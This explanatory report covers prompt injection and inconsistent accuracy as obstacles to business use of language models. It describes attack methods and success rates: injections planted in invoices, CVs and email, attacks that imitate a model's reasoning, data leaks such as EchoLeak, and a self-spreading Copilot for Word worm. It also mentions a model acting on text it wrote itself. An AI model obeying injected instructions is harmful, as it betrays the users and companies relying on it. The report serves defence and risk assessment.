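# Prompt injection and unreliable accuracy as barriers to using language models in business

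## What businesses ask of a language model, and two ways it falls short

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Companies want to use language models for ordinary office work, such as reading contracts and invoices, answering customers and looking things up in internal systems. Increasingly, they also want the models to act on the results, for example by sending the reply or paying the bill. Two weaknesses make this difficult. The first is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads can take control of what it does. The second is that even a model that is usually right sometimes makes mistakes.

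### Models, retrieval, tools and agents

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and extends it one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and providers measure and bill usage in tokens.

In a commercial product, the user writes only part of the prompt. The company behind the product puts its own instructions before the user's text, usually where the user can't see them. For example, it might tell the model to act as a financial assistant and keep its answers short. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these instructions the system prompt.

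A model as supplied by its developer lacks a company's own information, such as its price list or last week's email. In retrieval, search software finds company documents that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The prompt for one short question may therefore contain the product's instructions, an employee's question and several pages by people outside the company.

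A language model only produces text, so to let it act, developers give it a list of commands it may use (search the mailbox, look up an order, schedule a payment). Ordinary software detects those commands in the output and carries them out. The commands are called tools, and the software adds each result to the prompt as text. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command until the task is complete. The model itself doesn't have to change, so the same model that chats on a phone can work as an agent in an accounts department, with the same weaknesses.

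### Where companies use them

In consumer chat, a person asks something, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. But when a software firm builds a model into a product for other companies, such as a customer service desk or an accounting package, the buyers rely on it for their own business. Internal operations are a third case, in which a company uses a model on its own paperwork and systems.

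Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give some idea of the balance between the two business settings. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Employees were the main users of 52% of these systems, outside customers of 40%, and other software of the remaining 8%. The most common areas of use were finance and banking, technology, and corporate services, and 80% of the builders gave higher productivity as a reason for the project. The percentages are rough, because the sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and is already a year old. The lead of internal use is probably not due to chance, though, since interviewees said they deployed inside the company first because errors did less harm there and colleagues could catch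 them.

A model has to meet higher demands in both business settings than in consumer chat, partly because it holds data about people who never chose to use a language model. A simple chatbot holds mostly what its user typed, but a model in a personnel or accounts department can see salaries, customer records and suppliers' bank details. A product with many corporate buyers also handles the data of each buyer's customers.

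Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. Without that review, errors take effect unchecked. In their view, a 90% success rate can be good enough when an agent helps a person, but not when it works alone and nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong. Much business use creates pressure to remove the reviewer, because the company wants to save that person's time. Of the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed, 72% wanted to cut hours of human work. Fifteen of their 20 interview cases could run in the background, some in overnight batches, although people often still checked the final result.

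The number of errors also depends on how often the model is used. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a week, and gets a right answer 95% of the time, will get a wrong one about once every two weeks and may never notice. At the same accuracy, a company that runs a thousand tasks a day will get about fifty wrong results every day.

Finally, a business is usually bound by contracts. A consumer who gets a bad answer can ask again, but a company that sells a product has promised its customer that the product will do a stated job, and a company that buys goods owes its suppliers the right sum on the right day. A model error doesn't excuse the company from either obligation unless the parties negotiated an exception.

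### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the company or user it serves. It is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. A visitor to a shop's website might get the shop's assistant to disclose its system prompt or do something the shop had ruled out. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't use the system but puts instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate's CV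 contains text that the model takes as an instruction, and the model approves the candidate for interview. The recruiter is harmed despite having done nothing unusual. NIST likewise notes that in indirect attacks generally, the attacker is a third party and the victim is in many cases the user.

Preamble, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, found the prompt injection weakness while testing GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. That date comes from Preamble's own record, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026), but an outside account is consistent with it. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, credits Preamble's Jon Cefalu with reporting the problem to OpenAI in May and Riley Goodside with making it public in September.

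In his demonstration, Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence, and the model followed the instructions in the sentence instead of translating it. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that this was a security hole and proposed the name "prompt injection". He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a database command. Preamble had been calling its discovery "command injection". Willison has since pointed out that a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used "prompt injection" four months before he did.

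Attacks on a live product followed within days. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. For fun, strangers got it to recite its instructions and to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This embarrassed the startup, but at the time such attacks could hardly do more harm. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) the company's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recalls that the models of 2022 had no tools, internet access or company databases, so an attack could produce little beyond forbidden text or a wrong label. McHugh considers the danger far greater now that agents can reach files, programs and corporate data. He sells protection against such attacks, but his basic point holds regardless, because an attacker who controls a model can use whatever the model can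 use.

Indirect prompt injection got its name in February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could attack other people's systems remotely by planting text where a model was likely to retrieve it. Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker would be the one typing. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and their own test applications running on GPT-4. The possible results included stolen data, false summaries of documents, and injections that spread by email from one assistant to the next. The tests showed that such attacks could work but did not measure how often they would.

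People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by their target. Jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, and it can't happen unless the two are joined. The distinction is less clear in direct prompt injection, where the user is also the attacker, and NIST puts it in the same category as jailbreaking. Indirect injection is clearly different from jailbreaking because the user is a bystander.

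The distinction matters to a company choosing a model. Figures on how reliably a model refuses to discuss weapons measure its resistance to jailbreaking, and are of very little use for judging whether a supplier's invoice could cause the model to redirect a payment.

### Consistent accuracy

The other weakness, a lack of consistent accuracy, can cause failures without an attacker. Consistent accuracy means being right every time a task is repeated, reworded or slightly changed, not only on average. This is a stricter requirement than consistency alone. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome by running each task five times, and an agent that fails the same task all five times counts as perfectly consistent. A business wants an agent that succeeds all five times. One measure of this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts.

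An average also doesn't show what kind of failure a company faces. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file.

Some of these failures have no obvious single cause. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current. The technician follows it and the repair goes wrong, although no single part of the system seems to have broken. They propose defining reliability as the probability that the whole system performs correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it. The real incidents they list include a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited works that do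 not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court. The apparent cause was unchecked AI output, with no attack involved.

This is the main difference between the two weaknesses, and it means that a company that has tested for one has mostly not tested for the other. The error rate on ordinary work is a fair guide to future errors if the work stays much the same, but not to how often attacks will succeed. An attacker looks for the case where a failure would be most useful, rather than picking documents at random, and can try again after a miss by sending another email. Rabanser and colleagues therefore exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements. The two weaknesses sometimes overlap, and Greshake and colleagues mention incidents in which retrieved text triggered hostile behaviour in a chatbot without an attacker being involved.

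### An invented wholesaler

An example makes the quantities easier to follow. The wholesaler in it does not exist, and all its figures are invented.

The wholesaler's agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month and takes 20 steps on each. It opens the email, reads the invoice, finds the supplier's record, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and enters the amounts in the ledger, among other steps. The last step is the payment, which it can schedule itself. On 95% of invoices, it gets the supplier, amount, tax, bank account and date all correct.

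That leaves 500 invoices a month with mistakes. Many of the mistakes will be minor, like a delivery charge under the wrong heading, but a few will be bills that the wholesaler pays twice. The wholesaler can't tell from the 95% figure which 500 invoices are wrong. If every mistake were on an invoice in a foreign currency, a clerk could check only those, but if mistakes can be on any invoice, the clerk has to check all 10,000 to find all 500.

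A prompt injection can arrive in the same mailbox as the invoices. Anyone who knows the address can send the agent a document, and the agent that reads it can also schedule payments. The wholesaler cannot have the agent disregard everything a supplier writes about payment, because honest suppliers do change banks. If one of the month's 10,000 invoices comes from a fraudster and the attack works, the agent's accuracy for the month falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, but the misdirected payment could be the largest on the schedule.

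## Why a model can take text it reads for an instruction

When the wholesaler's agent opens an invoice, the invoice's text joins the company's instructions, the employee's request and the agent's earlier steps in the prompt, and the model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens. Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, which joins the sequence too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) contrasts the model, which receives everything through one channel, with a person, who can tell her own thoughts from other people's speech because they reach her through different channels.

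### One stream of tokens

The model first swaps each token for a long list of numbers, its embedding, which comes from a single table. The token for "pay" gets the same numbers whether the finance director wrote it or a stranger did. In the layers of calculation that follow, the model repeatedly updates the numbers at each position by drawing on the positions before it. This step is called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split it into two sums, which in simplified form look like this:

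$$h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} v_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} v_j$$

Here $h_c$ is the updated state at position $c$, $v_j$ is what position $j$ contributes, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight of that contribution. $T$ is the set of positions of trusted text, such as the company's instructions, and $U$ is the set of positions of untrusted text, such as the invoice. The model adds both sums into the same state and uses states like this one to produce its next output, which may be an ordinary word or a command to the payment system.

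If every weight in the second sum were zero at every layer, the invoice could not affect what the agent does, but the agent also couldn't enter the invoice's amount in the ledger. The agent can't do its job unless the stranger's text influences it somehow, and the difficulty is allowing only the right kind of influence.

### Labels and their order of priority

Providers divide the stream of text with labels that mark who is speaking. The labels began as a formatting trick, according to Ye and colleagues. In 2020, GPT-3 might reply to a question with another question, because it just continued the text. People got better results by laying out the prompt like a script, so that an answer was the most likely continuation. With ChatGPT in 2022, the script headings became special markers that software inserts. Providers later added a label for tool results, which now covers nearly everything an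 agent fetches from outside. Their software also neutralises any imitation markers that a user types, so an outsider usually can't forge the label itself.

The labels have ranks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the order at OpenAI, where they work: system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI itself writes the system message, the company that built the product writes as developer, and the results of tools come last. The researchers define priority by elimination. Start with every response the model could give, and let the highest-ranking instructions rule some out. Then go down the ranks. If $B_{i-1}$ is the set of responses still allowed and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the next speaker, the new set is

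$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Suppose the wholesaler's instructions say to pay only into accounts already on file, and an invoice asks for payment into a different one. The two conflict, so the model should ignore the invoice's request. But if the wholesaler never mentioned bank accounts, there is no conflict, and under the rule as written the model should follow the invoice's instruction. Ye and colleagues describe a stricter aim for tool results, that the model should use them as information and never obey them.

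Developers teach the order by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Guo and colleagues had a second model write messages that conflicted with higher-ranking instructions, test them on the model being trained, and revise them based on the results. A short program checked whether each response followed the higher-ranking instruction. Before this training, paid human attackers who could refine their attempts beat GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of the tasks they took on. Afterwards they beat it on 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task (52 on average, up from 33).

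That is a large improvement in what the model tends to do. The training adjusts the same numbers that produce all the model's other behaviour, without adding a component that checks the label before an instruction takes effect.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Databases do have such a component. SQL injection works when a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database parses the command before filling the gap, so it can only treat the text as a value to store or search for, however cleverly the visitor worded it.

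David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the resemblance between SQL injection and prompt injection is dangerous, because it leads experienced security staff to expect the same kind of fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, since programmers could fix its underlying cause. A language model can't be fixed in the same way because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no separate operations for following instructions and reading data. Training it to favour instructions, or marking certain passages as data, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

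David C suggests a different comparison, the "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer powers can induce to use its powers on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so a company should plan for the risk that remains. If it can't tolerate that risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model. He is also wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can always reword the attack.

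The models on sale have no mechanism to mark which tokens are instructions and which are data. In October 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, that no mechanism exists to mark a token's privileges, but researchers have built one. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible embeddings, the usual one when it belongs to an instruction and a rotated version of the same numbers when it belongs to data. The application sets which one each token gets. An email program, for example, would mark all incoming mail as data, and nothing written in the mail could change that.

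The researchers then trained several small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. On all four sets of indirect injection tests, attacks succeeded less often on average than they did against the same models trained the standard way. The best result was a drop from 14.7% to 4.9%, and the worst was a drop from 45% to 36%. The models were about as good at their legitimate tasks as the standard versions. The tests used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to the defense would probably succeed more often. The mark makes it easier for a model to learn the difference between instructions and data, but the model still has to learn it, because after the embedding both go through the same attention calculation.

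### Style counts for more than the label

An attacker usually can't forge a label, so it isn't obvious why a model would mistake a sentence on a web page for a request from the user when the sentence is correctly labelled as a tool result. Ye and colleagues looked for the reason inside the models.

The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal numbers instead of its output. To train it, they placed passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. Each passage stayed the same under every label, so the probe could learn only how the label changed the model's internal state. For any other token, the probe then uses that state to estimate the probability of each label. The researchers call the estimate for the user label "Userness".

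The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. With the correct labels, the passages of reasoning averaged 85% on the probe's score for reasoning, as expected. The same passages still scored 83% when the researchers deleted all the labels, and 85% when they put the entire conversation under the user label. Text written in the style of the model's reasoning had the same internal effect as the reasoning label, and when the style and the label conflicted, the style had the stronger effect.

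The result also held for tool output, the case that matters most to a company whose agent reads outside documents. The researchers took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. In the four models they probed, those messages kept a Userness of 76% to 88%, and the score for tool output never passed 20%. They compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and manner of speaking without checking identification, which usually works unless the stranger has dressed up on purpose.

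To test whether this affects what models do, they designed an attack in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, which a model normally acts on without further checks. In one experiment, an agent that could open a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. Ordinary injections in the page got the agent to send the file out in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one (gpt-oss-20b, at 26%). With the imitation added, the injections succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts.

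A second test was closer to jailbreaking, because the harmful requests came from the user. Absurd justifications in the imitated reasoning worked 60% of the time, almost as often as plausible ones (63%). Style mattered much more, since average success fell from 61% to 10% when another model reworded the planted text, keeping the argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning.

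The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work, before the model had produced any output. In 626 attempts of the second kind, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group whose planted text scored lowest for reasoning and 90% of the time in the group that scored highest. For ordinary injections against an agent, the researchers tested the same command in 212 different framings. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

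Because the command stayed the same, this is much better evidence about the cause than more successful attacks would be. But it comes from only four models, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Probing requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. Ye and colleagues report that those commercial models now mostly resist their attack. They think the models have learned to treat anything that resembles reasoning, including their own, as untrustworthy, and still don't track the labels properly. That may be right, but they have no probe results from those models to confirm it.

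The order of priority can also fail for reasons other than confusion about the speaker. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists several: a model may miss a relevant instruction, rank two instructions wrongly, or reason correctly but still give an answer that breaks the rule.

Some of the consequences can occur without an attacker. The later text appeared in the stream, the lower the probes scored it for the system label, and inserting extra system labels did not help. Ye and colleagues offer this as the reason long system prompts lose force. If so, a company weakens its payment rule by putting it at the end of a long list of instructions. The researchers also mention cases in which Claude wrote something that resembled a user's command and later treated it as one. An agent that needs a person's permission for important steps could make the same kind of mistake and act on permission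 it had written itself.

### Whether the flaw can be removed

Even if the success rate of prompt injection attacks can never be zero, it could still be low enough for a business to accept, because businesses accept many other risks that are above zero, such as card fraud. People who argue about a cure for prompt injection often miss this distinction.

The case for "never zero" is strong as long as the model itself has to keep instructions and data apart. Pant and colleagues proved that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee it, under three conditions: trusted and untrusted text go through the same calculation, nothing beyond an outsider's reach enforces a separation, and decisions such as whether to use a tool come out of that same calculation. One part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source.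 If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers to 1 when the patterns never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, for instance, even a perfect detector would be wrong 1% of the time. The embeddings are bound to overlap, since instructions and invoices use many of the same words. For the later layers, the proof assumes an overlap and doesn't derive one. Another part rests on the fact that the same content can take endlessly many forms, while training can cover only a finite number of them.

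The proof does not establish how high the rate must be, so it is consistent with one success in three attempts or one in a billion. Pant and colleagues accept that some defences work better than others. The proof also does not apply where separate software decides whether a command goes ahead, which is an option for companies that can accept the restrictions.

Most of the well-known sceptics also argue only that the risk will never reach zero. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. In the same post, OpenAI is optimistic about steadily reducing the risk in practice. That optimism is unsurprising because OpenAI sells agents, and its admission carries more weight for the same reason.

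Schneier and Raghavan are harsher in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, their January 2026 article on Schneier on Security. They call the problem unsolvable and say that no safeguard can block every attack on today's models. But their verdict applies only to current models, because they concede that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent and how much comes from training, or whether a single-channel model could be immune.

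Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognise that the text came from a tool and therefore has no authority, which would work however the attacker phrased it. Or it can recognise the attack as similar to ones it met in training, which fails when the attacker thinks of something new. They conclude that current models rely on the second, and that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can do the first. If they are right, a low success rate for known attacks is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed.

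Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that training can teach a model to resist unfamiliar attacks, though not completely. They trained their model on simple artificial conflicts between instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret when a user asks for it, and it also improved on attacks and subjects that were not in the training. The share of prompt injections it resisted in OpenAI's internal set rose from 44% to 100%. But when the researchers then trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

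Anthropic's staff make the strongest case that successful attacks can be rare enough. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying in the summer of 2026 that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and reports that an outside firm, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts on its coding agent without success. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 web-browsing scenarios. Both tests used Auto Mode, which adds software that scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 in the browsing test was 3.7%. The results are therefore better evidence that a whole system can make successful attacks very rare than that training alone can.

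Willison wants more independent confirmation. In June, he was impressed that 6,000 emails from strangers had failed to extract a secret from one man's AI assistant. He still advised against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Failed attacks can be good evidence that injections rarely succeed, provided the attackers were as skilled and motivated as the ones a company will face, but no number of them can prove that injections never succeed.

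The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on the damage a successful one would do. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, that a 1% success rate was still a "meaningful risk" in a browser agent. A company might compare a model with its own employees, since fraudsters deceive them too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends giving an agent the kind of limits a human in the same job would have, and predicts that a sufficiently intelligent model will resist manipulation better than a person. In one respect, the comparison with employees understates the model's risk. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so a text that deceives it at one company may well work at the others, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next.

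Even a model that never mistook text for an instruction would not protect the wholesaler from every fraudulent invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by supplying the details it passes to a tool. If an invoice just gives the fraudster's account number in the usual place, it contains no instruction for the model to ignore. The agent can catch the fraud only by comparing the number with a record that the sender can't change.

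## What a hijacked model can do inside a company

An attack on a company's agent has three stages. Hostile text arrives through a channel the company keeps open for ordinary business. The agent reads it while working with an employee's access. The agent then does what the attacker wants, which may be to leak data, take an action such as making a payment, or change a decision.

### The stages in an accounts department

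At the invented wholesaler, the attacker only needs to send one email to complete the first stage. The accounts mailbox exists to receive documents from outsiders, so the attacker doesn't need a password or an accomplice. Ordinary email security may not help much, because it scans for things like malicious attachments, and the email can contain only text.

In the second stage, the agent opens the invoice. A model can mistake text it reads for an instruction, so the attacker may be able to use the powers that the wholesaler gave the agent for its job.

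The outcome of the third stage depends on those powers. If the agent can answer emails, it could send a stranger the prices the wholesaler pays its other suppliers. If it can schedule payments, it could pay the stranger. Even an agent that only compares invoices with purchase orders could report that an inflated invoice matches its order, and a clerk who relied on the report would approve the payment.

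The same injection can therefore do far more damage in one agent than in another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that an injection may do little in an agent with narrow permissions but cause data theft or unauthorised changes in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. The brief also warns about agents that keep notes from one task to the next. If an injection put a false bank account into the notes on a supplier, the wholesaler's agent could still be using that account months after someone had deleted the email.

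### Outsiders' text in internal systems

Starting with internal use limits the harm from ordinary errors, but it protects less against attacks, because an agent used only by employees can still read text written by outsiders, such as CVs, customers' support tickets and invoices. Some outside text gets in without anyone opening it. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes meeting invitations that appear in an employee's calendar, where an assistant may read them, before the employee has accepted them.

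People also lose track of where outside text came from as it moves around a company. An employee saves a supplier's attachment in a shared folder, and a colleague pastes two paragraphs of it into a report. Months later, search software retrieves the report for someone in another department, who thinks of it as a company document.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outward-facing agents are more exposed to untrusted text, while agents inside an organisation can become insider threats, a security term for people who misuse access their employer gave them. An internal assistant could easily be more dangerous than a chatbot on a shop's website, even if it processes only one hostile email a year, because it might have access to everything its user can open. The chatbot is used by thousands of strangers but may have access to little more than the catalogue.

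A software firm that sells an agent to other companies holds all its clients' data, and the agent reads text from those clients' customers and suppliers, who are strangers to the firm. How far an attack can spread depends on how the firm built the product. If the agent can read every client's records and only its instructions tell it to keep them separate, an email to one client could expose another client's data. If ordinary software gives the agent only one client's records for each task, the damage should be limited to that client.

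Even in the safer design, the clients share any flaw in the product and usually can't fix it themselves. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that by mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attack requires all three, so removing any one prevents it, but doing so often makes the agent less useful.

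It is expensive because useful office work tends to need all three. Much of what companies want to hand over is correspondence, in which someone takes a message from an outsider, looks something up in the company's records, and replies. Each step supplies one part of the trifecta. The same happens in quite different departments:

| Task | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
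| Answering customers | Order histories, addresses | The customers' emails | The replies |
| Handling invoices | Prices, bank details, purchase orders | The invoices | Queries to suppliers |
| Arranging job interviews | Applications, salary ranges | CVs and covering letters | Messages to candidates |
| Researching a new supplier | Budgets, draft contracts | Web pages | Requests to websites |

Companies are most likely to overlook the ways a hijacked model can send data out. An agent that can't send email may still be able to open a web page, and as Willison points out, any request to a website can carry data to whoever runs it. Developers therefore restrict which pages an agent may open, but the restrictions can have gaps. Willison describes one in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, his running notes on the subject. In July 2026, Ayush Paul found a gap in Claude's restrictions and got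 the assistant to leak a user's name, home city and employer, all saved from earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it closed the gap.

In June 2025 Willison listed 17 cases of this kind of theft, going back to April 2023, in products including ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. That repair protects the data but leaves the model as easy to hijack as before, so the next route someone finds will work too. It also depends on one vendor controlling the whole product. A company that connects one supplier's mail tool to another's file tool can create the trifecta itself, and neither supplier can prevent it.

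### Corrupted decisions

The trifecta is a rule about data theft, but an attacker may have a different goal. For example, a model that scores job applications, with no internet access and no output except the score, has no way to leak data, but a candidate can still gain a great deal by getting the model to raise their score.

Some job candidates are trying to manipulate hiring AI with instructions hidden in their CVs. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, presented in September 2025, Akdemir and Levy report finding such instructions in real CVs on Indeed, the job site where they work. In every case they identified, the job seeker had used very small white type that a recruiter would not see. They don't say how many such CVs they found or whether any of the candidates benefited.

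To test whether such text could work, they ran offline experiments on a system that rates how well a CV meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. In each experiment, the system rated the same 50 job-candidate pairs on a total of 485 criteria, first with the original CVs and then with a planted text added. They counted an attack as a success if the share of zeros fell by more than chance would explain. They ran 1,200 experiments, one for each combination of ten planted texts, five OpenAI models and 24 ways of setting up the prompt and the response.

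The attacks measurably shifted the ratings across a batch of CVs in 0.8% of experiments with o4-mini, the most resistant model, and 52.1% with gpt-4.1-mini, the least resistant. The second figure doesn't mean that half of all dishonest candidates would get a better score. Warnings in the prompt, together with marks around the candidate's text, made the attacks much less effective. With the best set-up for each model, none of the ten attack texts worked on four of the five models, and two still worked on the smallest, gpt-4.1-nano. But the ten texts were fixed in advance, and Akdemir and Levy had not yet measured whether the warnings made the ratings of honest CVs worse.

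An employer would have trouble noticing this kind of attack, because no data leaves the company and no money goes missing. The recruiter sees one more candidate with a high score, and the applicant who misses out on an interview never learns why.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection to include false information as well as instructions. Under this definition, planted content is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. In one example, a buyer asks an online marketplace for a refund on damaged goods. She is the authority on why she wants the refund, but the marketplace's order record determines the amount. Her evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99, but the record allows only $899.99.

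The researchers, most of them at Amazon, built 90 such cases in three settings. One setting is a company's internal assistant that reads documents from vendors, partners and clients. The attacker is always a legitimate participant who can write only in his own documents and doesn't know exactly what the agent's task will be. Against five models with no added defence, 17.0% of attacks succeeded. False statements about the rules, the available options or the current situation worked more often, on average, than direct demands for the harmful result.

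Software that restricted the agent's use of its tools barely helped, and 15.4% of attacks still succeeded. An agent handling a refund has to issue one anyway, so restricting its tools doesn't stop an attack that changes only the amount. The percentages probably overstate the danger from any single planted document, because Zhang and colleagues matched every attack with a task that would bring the agent to the targeted decision, which a real attacker can't arrange.

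In the wholesaler's case, the attacker would be a real supplier who bills $10,900 for a $10,000 order and includes a false explanation for the difference. If the agent accepts the explanation, it uses the proper tool to pay the supplier's account on file. The agent already makes mistakes on about 500 invoices a month, so an auditor who found the overpayment would have good reason to think it was another mistake.

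### Three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot

The best-known leak is EchoLeak, which researchers at the security startup Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot after studying it for about three months. In their demonstration, the attacker had no access to the target company's systems or to Copilot and could only email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question during normal work, it read the email along with internal documents, and confidential data went to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and two other safeguards against data leaving. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

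Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May, and took five months to fix the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered that very long. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix slightly earlier, to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that none of them had been affected.

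EchoLeak was new because the victim didn't have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete theft of data from a product in use. They also report no sign that anyone except the researchers used it, and other researchers had demonstrated leaks from commercial products since 2023.

Gruss worried that the same kind of flaw could affect other firms' agents, and Goldman reports that he named Salesforce's Agentforce. Customer-management software like Salesforce's fits the trifecta well because it holds client lists and sales records, takes in whatever strangers type into a contact form, and is meant to help staff write back.

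The second flaw, in Copilot for Word, is harder to repair. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes an attack by Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, that needed only one Word document with hidden instructions in a company's files. When an employee used the document as a source for a report, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the instructions into the report, which could then spread them to other documents even if the original was deleted. Copilot could also find the original document by itself while searching the employee's files.

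Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft privately on 6 March 2026. An update in early April blocked his original version, but a reworded one worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and by the next day he had got the attack to work on that too. He published in late July, 144 days after reporting it, with the attack still working. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* quotes Microsoft as saying it had "addressed the findings", but the company gave no date for a complete fix.

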